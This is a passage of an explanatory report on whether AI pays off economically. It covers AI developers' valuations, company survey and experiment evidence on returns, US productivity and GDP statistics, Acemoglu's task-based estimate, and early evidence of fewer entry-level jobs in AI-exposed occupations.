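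Cheaper computing does not help everyone in the industry equally. Better software lets existing chips do more work, so their owners may gain. But if costs fall because of better chips, the owners of older ones lose, and the time they have to earn back their spending shrinks from six years toward three. A developer that rents by the month could then move to cheaper computers, but one with long contracts it cannot cancel would have to keep paying for the old capacity.

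Even if the developers earn back what they spend, their shares could be too expensive. When Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, PitchBook calculated that the price made sense only if the company had revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Its estimated margin was already in that range, but its revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 60% a year to reach five to seven times its third-quarter rate by 2030. By late October, Tully reported, investors expected the company to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when its shares began trading. For people who bought at that price to earn the same return, the company would have to make about twice as much profit, or the same profit much sooner.

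## Do the companies that use AI get a return on it?

Most companies that use AI have yet to see a return on it. Some say it has raised their profits, a few of them by a lot, but executives surveyed around the start of 2026 put the average gain in productivity at well under 1%. Researchers have measured much bigger gains on particular tasks, but much of the benefit from the time workers save doesn't show up in their companies' accounts.

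### How many companies use AI

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, up from 78% in 2024. The figure comes from a yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which asks people whether their employer regularly uses AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same share from McKinsey's next survey, run in May and June 2026.

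The US Census Bureau finds far fewer users. Every two weeks it asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, up from 17.3% in November 2025.

Part of the gap comes from company size. Most businesses are tiny, and the Census Bureau's headline figure counts every business equally. By contrast, more than a third of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, broke the Census figures down by size and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four. The share is also higher when measured by employees instead of firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026),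 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

The share of businesses that report using AI also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of businesses said yes. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, imagines one business that needs AI to make what it sells and another that has only automated its customer service. Both use AI in some sense, but the old question could easily miss the second. The Bureau then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17.3%. In October 2026, after a presidential order, it changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence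 or AI)". The figures above predate that change, but it could affect later ones.

Even surveys from the same months can give very different results. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 78% of US firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, while Bonney and colleagues found 18% for the same period. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives which technologies their firm currently used, from a list that included text generation, image creation and robotics. The list may have reminded executives of tools they would otherwise have forgotten, and the question did not limit them to the past two weeks.

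None of these figures measures how much a company uses AI. A firm could count as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or the firm has rebuilt its call centre around AI. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it at work. Among the firms Bonney and colleagues counted as users, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* describes business use as "largely experimental".

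Companies are using AI more extensively, especially large ones. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. That share was up from 27% a year earlier, while at smaller organisations it stayed at 22%.

### What executives report

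Yotzov and colleagues have the broadest evidence on returns, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Of those executives, 89% said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%, which implies an average of about 2.6% among the 11% that reported any effect.

The survey has unusual strengths. Central banks helped recruit the executives, who took part without pay, and the US and UK panels' past answers about sales and employment closely match national statistics. But the answers about AI are estimates. Executives chose between broad categories, such as a rise of less than 5%, which the researchers counted as 2.5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent might well have chosen "no impact". Sales per employee also leaves out what the firm paid for AI,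 so it can rise without the firm getting a return.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they had seen so far. They are good at forecasting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but their forecasts about AI have no track record yet. McKinsey's surveys give some reason for caution, since the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce in 2025 was about double the share who reported a year later that it had.

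Tinkoff and colleagues asked more directly about profit. Of their 1,719 respondents, 37% said AI had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, roughly its operating profit. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and called its impact significant. Neither share had changed much since 2025, although more organisations were using AI widely. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits, which makes the lack of progress more believable.

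Gains were easier to find inside particular departments. About 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply-chain management said it had cut costs there, mostly by 10% or less. A saving of that size can be too small to notice in a company's total costs, or higher spending elsewhere can cancel it out.

The best-known negative result is much weaker than its fame suggests. In July 2025, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called NANDA reported that 95% of corporate generative AI efforts had produced no return, despite spending of $30 billion to $40 billion. Global Finance describes this as 95% of *projects*, in a study of more than 300 publicly disclosed ones, while Quartz describes it as 95% of *enterprises*. The difference is large because a company that tries 20 projects and makes a fortune from only one has had a return, even though 95% of its projects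 failed.

The sample was also small and unrepresentative. Besides the public disclosures, the group relied on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of people at industry conferences. Companies seldom publish how a pilot project affected their profits, so "no return" can mean that nobody measured one. Companies also run pilots to find out cheaply what doesn't work, and many of the pilots in the study were less than a year or two old. The study is reasonable evidence that early projects often stalled, but the 95% is not a reliable estimate for companies in general.

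Global Finance also cites a larger survey, in which the consultancy Deloitte asked 1,854 executives about AI agents in 2025. Only 10% were getting "significant" returns, yet 85% of the organisations surveyed had increased spending on AI over the previous year.

### What experiments find

Survey data make it hard to separate the effects of AI from existing differences between companies that adopt it and those that don't. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so a firm that uses AI and does well may have been doing well before it adopted AI. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing similar workers, or similar tasks, with and without AI.

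In the classic study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. It did so in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the tool with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved about 14% to 15% more problems per hour, and beginners gained the most. The assistant predates ChatGPT, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains one of the best demonstrations that AI can raise output in an ordinary job.

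Stanford HAI also lists gains of 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output, but smaller gains in work that needs deeper reasoning. Researchers tend to study tasks whose results are easy to count, and these may be the tasks where AI helps most. If so, an average across such studies would overstate the gain for a whole company.

A 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had the opposite result. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they already knew well. The programmers listed tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

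Sixteen people working on familiar code cannot represent all programmers, and their tools dated from early 2025. METR's later follow-up suggested a speed-up, although its range of uncertainty still included no effect. Some programmers in the follow-up also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, METR's estimate of the speed-up was too low.

The 2025 trial is still a reason to be cautious about people's own estimates of their productivity. METR's programmers were confident that AI had helped them, but timing their work showed that they were wrong. Among Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents who used AI at work, 80% said it had improved their productivity. Many of them are probably right, since the tools had improved a great deal by mid-2026.

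All three studies tested older tools than the agents companies were adopting in 2026, so the time saved per task is probably larger now. But the share of respondents who reported higher profits stayed the same between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, even though the tools improved considerably in that time.

### From saved time to profit

Suppose a company has sales of $110 million and costs of $100 million, including $40 million to employ 500 people. AI can help with tasks that take up a fifth of their time, and it cuts the time those tasks need by 30%. This frees 6% of all working time, worth $2.4 million.

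Somebody has to check the AI's work and correct its mistakes. If that takes a third of the time saved, $1.6 million is left. The checking may fall mostly on middle managers and ordinary staff. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of those who used AI reported some strain from it, such as mental fatigue or more AI output than they could handle, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

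The remaining time is worth money only if the company can use it. A programmer who finishes early may have to wait two days for a colleague to approve the code, in which case the customer gets the product no sooner. Employees may also take some of the saved time as longer breaks. If half the remaining time is lost in these ways, the company has $0.8 million of useful savings. The AI costs $50 per employee per month, or $0.3 million a year, so the final gain is $0.5 million.

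The table compares this with a more optimistic case, in which agents cut the time needed for half of all work by 60% and cost four times as much. The shares lost to checking, waiting and slack are the same in both cases.

| Per year | Assistant | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working time freed | 6% | 30% |
| Value of that time | $2.4 million | $12.0 million |
| Left after checking and rework | $1.6 million | $8.0 million |
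| Left after waiting and slack | $0.8 million | $4.0 million |
| Left after paying for the AI | $0.5 million | $2.8 million |
| Share of the company's total costs | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The assistant's 30% saving on a fifth of the work amounts to a 0.5% saving for the company. An ordinary pay rise could mask a saving that small, and an executive could truthfully say in a survey that AI had made no difference. The saving would still add 5% to the company's $10 million profit, about the level at which Tinkoff and colleagues call an organisation a "high performer". Only 6% of their respondents claimed to have reached that level.

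Even this gain depends on the company turning the time saved into lower costs or more sales. Lowering costs usually means cutting staff or overtime, and selling more requires customers who want to buy more. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in many functions or had invested in changing their operations. After accounting for both factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. This fits the idea that saving workers time does little to lower a company's costs until it reorganises their work.

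Reorganising is expensive because a company may have to retrain staff, connect old databases to new software and run two systems side by side for a while. If this costs $1 million, the company in the first column needs two years to earn it back, and in the first year its accounts look worse because of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues found that high performers stood out for redesigning their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. But these companies may also be better managed in other ways, so copying their methods might not produce the same results.

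Competition can take away the remaining gain. Rivals can buy the same AI, and if they cut their prices by about 0.45%, the company may have to match them. That would cost it $0.5 million in sales, its entire gain, and the benefit would go to its customers. A company's savings can also come at the expense of its suppliers. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. The software company loses that sale, so average profits across companies may hardly change.

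Agents could change these figures quickly, as the second column shows. The share of the saving lost to checking will rise if agents produce work faster than people can check it. If agents can reliably check their own work, that share will fall and companies will keep much more of the saving.

### Did the panel's claim still hold in late 2026?

The most recent evidence on the panel's claim about companies' returns is a late October 2026 note by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. The note was the source of the "zero financial payoff" headlines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, explains that Slok divided the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, into seven technology giants and the other 493. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the seven and flat at the rest.

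Slok's figures come from companies' results rather than executives' impressions. They support the panel's finding, but they cannot show that the payoff is zero. He did not compare companies that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't. Fuel prices and interest rates rose in 2026, so margins might have fallen without AI. A gain of half a percent at some of the 493 companies would also be too small to see in their average. Competition might explain why margins are flat, but if AI had made these companies much more productive, their revenue per worker would probably have risen.

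The seven giants are not good evidence that using AI pays either, because several, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, profit from other companies' spending on AI.

Slok also argues that mainstream companies are pulling back and have started to treat AI as a cost that reduces their margins. Other evidence only partly supports this. About 20% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI, but most expected their organisation to invest more. Willison notes that a chart Apollo published in September 2025 appeared to show adoption slowing at large companies. But on the Census Bureau's newer question, adoption at firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. Companies that keep buying AI presumably expect it to be worth the money, though many also bought it in 2025 and reported no gain.

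Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, is more hopeful than Slok and expects AI investment to pay off eventually through higher productivity and profits across the economy. Slok doubts that ordinary companies will easily turn cheap AI into higher revenue, because he thinks most of the intelligence a business needs is judgement. They disagree mainly about the future, and Hatzius's forecast is compatible with the panel's finding that AI is not yet paying its way.

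The panel's claim therefore still held in late 2026 for the average company outside the technology industry, although a minority of companies reported a gain in profit. The claim is least certain for large companies that have recently expanded their use of agents, because their full-year accounts for 2026 will not appear until 2027.

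## Does AI show up in productivity and growth statistics?

Spending on AI clearly shows up in US growth figures, but economists cannot tell how much growth, if any, comes from using it. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, and some economists attribute part of the increase to AI. But AI's likely effect so far is about the size of routine revisions to the figures. The panel could therefore be right that the statistics show no visible effect, even if AI is already raising productivity.

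### How statisticians measure productivity

The US government measures labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The headline figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. It excludes government, non-profit organisations and households, so it would not reflect the benefit if AI helped tax officials or state-school teachers work faster.

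Output per hour can rise without any improvement in how people work. If a bakery buys a second oven, each baker makes more bread per hour with the same methods. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to exclude such gains. Statisticians calculate TFP growth by taking the growth in output and subtracting the growth in labour and in capital (such as buildings, machines and software), each weighted by its share of costs.

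The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) that output grew by 2.6% in 2025, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%. It puts the combined growth of the two inputs at 1.7%, which implies weights of about 38% on capital and 62% on labour. Subtracting 1.7% from 2.6% leaves 0.9% for growth in total factor productivity, which the Bureau gives as 0.8% because it works with unrounded numbers.

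Data centres are capital, like the bakery's oven, so building a lot of them can raise output per hour across the country even if AI makes nobody else's work more efficient. TFP is therefore the better test of whether AI is useful to the rest of the economy. However, a half-empty data centre adds to capital before it adds much to output, which can hold TFP down for a while.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

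US labour productivity grew by 2.3% in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED data series *Nonfarm Business Sector*. The last row of the table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 2022 | –1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 2.9% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

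Quarterly figures vary much more. The most recent is high, and *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives it as an annual rate of 3.6%, which is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The true figure may be higher, because more output from the same hours would mean higher productivity, and three weeks later the government raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). One good quarter proves little, though, and forecasters expect a slower one next. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% GDP growth for the last quarter of the year.

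Businesses used AI more in 2025 than in 2024, yet labour productivity growth slowed, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that TFP growth fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. If AI were the main force behind productivity, growth should have risen. The slowdown doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from AI, because many other things affect productivity in a single year.

### The dispute over 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-support study, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's gains had become visible. According to Stanford HAI's summary, he pointed out that US productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade, and that output was growing faster than the labour used to produce it. A yearly revision had just lowered the official count of jobs while estimates of output held up, which implied more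 output per worker.

Official figures for productivity growth in 2025 have all been lower than Brynjolfsson's 2.7%, which he wrote before there was one for the whole year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published a figure of 2.2% in March, using the lower job count. It fell to 2.1% later that month, as FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported, and was 2.3% by August. Output was also weaker than expected at the end of the year, with GDP growing at an annual rate of just 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown's figures.

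Growth of 2.3% is still well above 1.4%, so his argument doesn't depend on the exact number. The choice of comparison matters more. Labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. From 2022 to 2025, a period that includes the 2022 decline, growth averaged only about 1.4% a year, which shows no acceleration. Measured from 2023, growth is 2.4% and could be described as a boom.

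Several economists doubt that AI is showing up in the productivity statistics. Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, object that productivity had picked up before many people used generative AI. Torsten Slok of Apollo wrote in October that there were "still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). An Economist article, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, calls AI "largely invisible in the macroeconomic data". It relies on the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine out of ten executives saw no gain.

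The good years may also have other explanations. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, suggests that employers have been getting more work out of their existing staff. Average weekly hours have stayed at about 34 for three years while output has grown. If that is the cause, growth will slow once the slack is used up, whereas gains from AI should continue as the tools spread.

The objection about timing is the best of these, but it shows only that the pickup could have happened without AI. Some of the earlier causes may have faded since 2023 and AI may have made up the difference, which would make total growth look steady. A rise in total productivity fits Brynjolfsson's account, but it would look the same whatever had caused it.

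### AI as spending

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%.

Spending on AI equipment adds less to US GDP when the equipment is imported. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If a US company buys a $30,000 server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and GDP does not change. For this reason, James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) calls AI's net contribution "more modest" than the investment figures suggest.

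The $41 billion data centre in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates includes $28 billion of computing equipment. If three quarters of that equipment is imported, imports are $21 billion and building the site adds $20 billion to US GDP. The $41 billion reported in headlines would then be about twice the project's contribution to GDP.

Imports also matter when judging a widely quoted estimate that AI infrastructure accounted for half of US GDP growth in 2025. Suppose, using invented but realistic figures, that a $30 trillion economy grows by 2%, or $600 billion, in a year when AI investment rises by $300 billion.

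| Share of the extra AI investment that is imported | Added to GDP | Contribution to growth | Share of all growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 billion | 1.0 percentage point | 50% |
| 30% | $210 billion | 0.7 points | 35% |
| 60% | $120 billion | 0.4 points | 20% |
| 80% | $60 billion | 0.2 points | 10% |

In this example, AI accounts for half of growth only if companies import none of the extra equipment. Most advanced chips come from factories in Asia, so the lower rows are more plausible for the United States. Those rows may slightly understate AI's contribution, because the price of an imported server can include profits that belong to an American chip designer.

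These rows don't show how much the economy would have grown without AI. Some builders and electricians would have worked on something else, and Rainey reports that investment in homes fell at a rate of 3.3% as data centres crowded out home building. This displacement makes AI's contribution look too big. But rising technology shares have also made many households richer, and they may have spent more as a result, which would make AI's contribution look too small.

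Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If the big technology companies spend $800 billion in 2026 and $800 billion again in 2027, their spending will add nothing to growth in 2027. If they cut it to $600 billion, the cut will reduce growth, even though $600 billion would have seemed very high in 2024.

Sales of AI to other businesses don't show that AI is raising output either. When a law firm pays $60,000 for an AI assistant, the developer's contribution to GDP rises by $60,000, but the law firm's falls by the same amount, because statisticians count a company's contribution as its sales minus the inputs it buys from other businesses. The total rises only if the firm does more work or saves on something else. So OpenAI and Anthropic could keep multiplying their revenue from business customers without raising national output, if those customers got no benefit from the AI.

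### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, made the best-known sceptical forecast in 2024. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI, and also quotes Brynjolfsson, who sees "the potential to have massive productivity gains". Acemoglu's method is simple enough to redo with other numbers. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the fraction of their cost saved.

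1. AI can help with tasks that make up about 20% of the economy.
2. Within ten years, companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks. That is 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a TFP gain of about 0.7%.

This is the gain for the whole decade, so it comes to less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year estimate to about 0.5%, arguing that the early experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

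His inputs were reasonable in early 2024 but are now out of date. The 27% came from experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which often needs cameras and custom software, whereas a company can try a language model for a monthly fee. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year.

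The next table changes Acemoglu's inputs one at a time and then all together, with labour at 55% of costs throughout. The new values are guesses that agents can help with twice as many tasks as chatbots could, that half of those tasks are worth doing with AI, and that AI saves half the labour cost after people have checked its work.

| | Tasks AI can help with | Share of those done with AI | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
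|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu in 2024 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| More tasks | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Wider use | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Bigger savings | 20% | 23% | 50% | 1.3% |
| All three | 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.5% |

The last row comes to about 0.5 percentage points a year. That is near the bottom of the range projected for the US and UK by economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Stanford HAI gives that range as 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for labour productivity. A gain of 0.5 points would be large by historical standards, but far below the explosive growth that some AI developers predict.

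Each change alone roughly doubles Acemoglu's result, and all three together multiply it by eight. Economists who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore reach very different forecasts. Adoption is probably the hardest of the three to predict from AI's abilities, because it also depends on managers, regulators and customers.

The formula leaves out anything AI makes possible for the first time, such as a drug no one would otherwise have discovered. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development. If so, the gains could keep growing after companies have automated every task worth automating, and even 5.5% would be too low. The formula also leaves out the cost of reorganising companies around AI, which reduces the gains in the early years.

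Acemoglu's method can also roughly estimate AI's effect so far. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI employed 32% of US workers around the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that AI could help with 40% of all tasks and saves 30% of the labour cost when it is used. If those firms use it for a third of the tasks it could help with, the total gain so far would be 0.7%. If they use it for only a tenth, which may be closer to the truth given how lightly most of them use it, the gain would be 0.2%. Over three years, that is between 0.07 and 0.23 percentage points a year.

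Other estimates vary at least as much. Stanford HAI lists a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI has raised labour productivity by 1.1% to 1.3%, extrapolated from the time workers say it saves them. It also lists an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI currently contributes 0.01 percentage points to TFP. The St. Louis figure is probably too high, because workers can badly misjudge how much time they save, as METR's trial with programmers showed, and saving time doesn't always lead to more output.

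An effect of 0.2 percentage points a year would be worth tens of billions of dollars, but nobody could detect it in the national figures. The official estimate for 2025 has changed by 0.2 points since March. Quarterly estimates change more. In June, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.3%, and by September it had raised the figure to 0.8%.

### Why the gains might be late

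Factories gained little from electricity at first. In the 1880s and 1890s, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came decades later, when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of clustering them around a shaft, and could build cheaper single-storey factories. American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

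Computers followed a similar path. Companies bought them in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity grew slowly. The Nightly's article notes that much of the 1990s revival came from retail, where chains used computers to change how they moved and stocked goods. It argues that companies have hardly begun to reorganise around AI like this.

Brynjolfsson and fellow economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this history into a theory called the productivity J-curve. When a company reorganises, statisticians count the hours its employees spend on the work, but mostly not the new procedures, trained staff and tidier data those hours produce, so measured productivity falls. Later, that uncounted investment helps the company produce more, and measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

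For example, a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of output a year. One year it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9.5 million. Statisticians record a 5% drop in productivity, although the five have built a system worth about $0.5 million. The next year all 100 are back at their usual jobs, and the new system raises output to $10.8 million. Statisticians record a gain of almost 14%, although output is only 8% above the original $10 million.

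The theory is plausible, but on its own it is hard to prove wrong, because weak measured productivity can be explained as the dip and strong productivity as the recovery. Brynjolfsson's reading of 2025 is right only if the US is already past the bottom of the curve. That fits poorly with the evidence that most firms use AI lightly, since firms that have not reorganised have not made the investment that would produce later gains.

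The historical comparisons also have a selection problem. Economists remember electricity and computers because they eventually paid off, while expensive technologies that never did are less well known. AI differs from both in ways that could help it pay off sooner. Stanford HAI estimates that 53% of people had adopted generative AI within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and most of them needed no new equipment. But investors also need returns sooner, because AI chips may lose most of their value in three to six years, whereas a factory owner could keep an electric motor for decades.

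### How to tell a delay from an absence

A lack of change in national productivity growth is good evidence against a very large gain from AI but weak evidence against a moderate one, and more years of data would help only slowly. If AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as in the last row of the table on Acemoglu's inputs, other causes could easily hide the gain, because they might typically push each year's growth up or down by one point. Averaging over several years reduces this noise, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of years. It would take 16 years for the gain to be twice as large as the remaining uncertainty, the usual standard for a clear result. If AI added two points a year, one or two years might be enough.

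Comparisons between industries and companies could give an answer much sooner. If the gains are only delayed, productivity growth should pick up first in the industries that use AI most, and after they adopt it. Companies that reorganised in 2024 should by now be pulling ahead of similar ones that started in 2026. Companies should also be spending heavily on retraining and redesign, because the J-curve explanation depends on that hidden investment. If heavy users are no further ahead after three or four years of reorganising, a delay will no longer be a good explanation.

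Some early evidence of this kind favours a delay. Stanford HAI cites a study of 12,000 European firms in which AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4%, and by more at firms that spent more on training. If a tenth of an economy's firms gained 4% and were of typical size, average productivity would rise by about 0.4%, which is again too little to stand out. The data end in 2024, before agents were in wide use, so data from later years should provide a stronger test.

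If labour productivity keeps rising while total factor productivity (TFP) stays weak, the most likely explanation is that the country has more data centres and other equipment per worker, not that AI has made work more efficient. The 2025 figures slightly favour that explanation, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* raised the 2024 TFP estimate by 0.2 points nine months after it was first published, so the 2025 figure may change too.

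### What GDP leaves out

Even perfect GDP figures would miss most of what free AI tools are worth to their users. The consumer surplus of $172 billion a year is an attempt to measure that value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran online experiments with 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026, asking users how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. Someone who would want $500 values the tools much more than someone who would accept $5.

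The average among US users in 2026 was $125 a month. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives the $172 billion. The year before, 95 million users and an average of $98 gave $112 billion.

People value the tools unevenly, which the average doesn't show. The median user wanted only $11.40 to give them up. If every user wanted that amount, the total surplus would be about $16 billion. Most of the surplus therefore comes from a minority who would demand much more, and a few hundred respondents with very high answers can shift the national estimate by billions.

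People also tend to ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so the $172 billion may exceed what users would spend if the free versions disappeared. GDP may already include some of this value. Stanford HAI notes that people who use AI for work value it more, and if AI helps a freelance translator take on more jobs, her extra income counts towards GDP. The estimate also leaves out harm to others, such as victims of AI-assisted fraud.

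Taken at face value, $172 billion is a little over half a percent of US GDP. Including the year's $60 billion increase would have raised GDP growth by about 0.2 percentage points. This is comparable to the rough estimates of AI's effect on productivity, and neither is large enough to transform the national figures.

GDP can also undercount AI that people pay for. To measure real output, statisticians have to decide how much of a price increase is inflation and how much reflects a better product. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because developers have added AI features. If a $100 program now costs $110 because an AI assistant makes it 10% more useful, real output has grown by 10%. If statisticians treat the $10 as inflation, they record no growth in output or productivity from the improvement.

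## What has AI done to jobs so far?

AI has not caused large job losses across the US economy, but it has probably made some office jobs harder for young people to get. The panel similarly concluded that entry-level employment is falling in sectors highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information services, but that the overall effect is uncertain and studies conflict. Most researchers agree that young people in these jobs have fallen behind, but they disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

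### How researchers measure exposure

An occupation is highly exposed if AI could do, or speed up, a large share of its tasks. The most widely used exposure scores come from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. For each task listed in a US government database of occupations, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, of which eight score 1 and six score 0.5, its exposure is 11 out of 20, or 55%.

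A high score doesn't mean employers will need fewer people. If programmers can write software in half the time, a company might employ half as many, or order twice as much software because each program is cheaper.

Some researchers study how people use AI. Anthropic, for example, publishes an index that matches conversations with Claude to occupations. It separates automation, where the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, where the user works on the task with the model. The index covers only Anthropic's models, whose users may not be typical.

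### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. The economists used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

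Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it also grown by 10%. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

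Firms mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people, and did not dismiss more of them. Base pay in jobs exposed to AI hardly changed relative to other jobs, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The fall was also steepest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. When an occupation's automation score was one standard deviation higher, its employment of young workers grew by about 10 percentage points less, and the difference was smaller for older workers. Using Claude to augment people's work had no such link with falling employment. This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt jobs where people delegate tasks to a chatbot more than jobs where they use one to help them work.

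Young workers suffer most, possibly because new graduates mainly offer textbook knowledge, which language models have also learned. Experienced staff know things nobody has written down, such as which clients tend to change their minds.

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports an even larger fall in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25, of nearly 20% from 2024. The first edition of the payroll study gave almost the same figure but measured it from a peak in late 2022. If the AI Index took its figure from that study, the decline happened over nearly three years, and part of it came before most companies used AI much.

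### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

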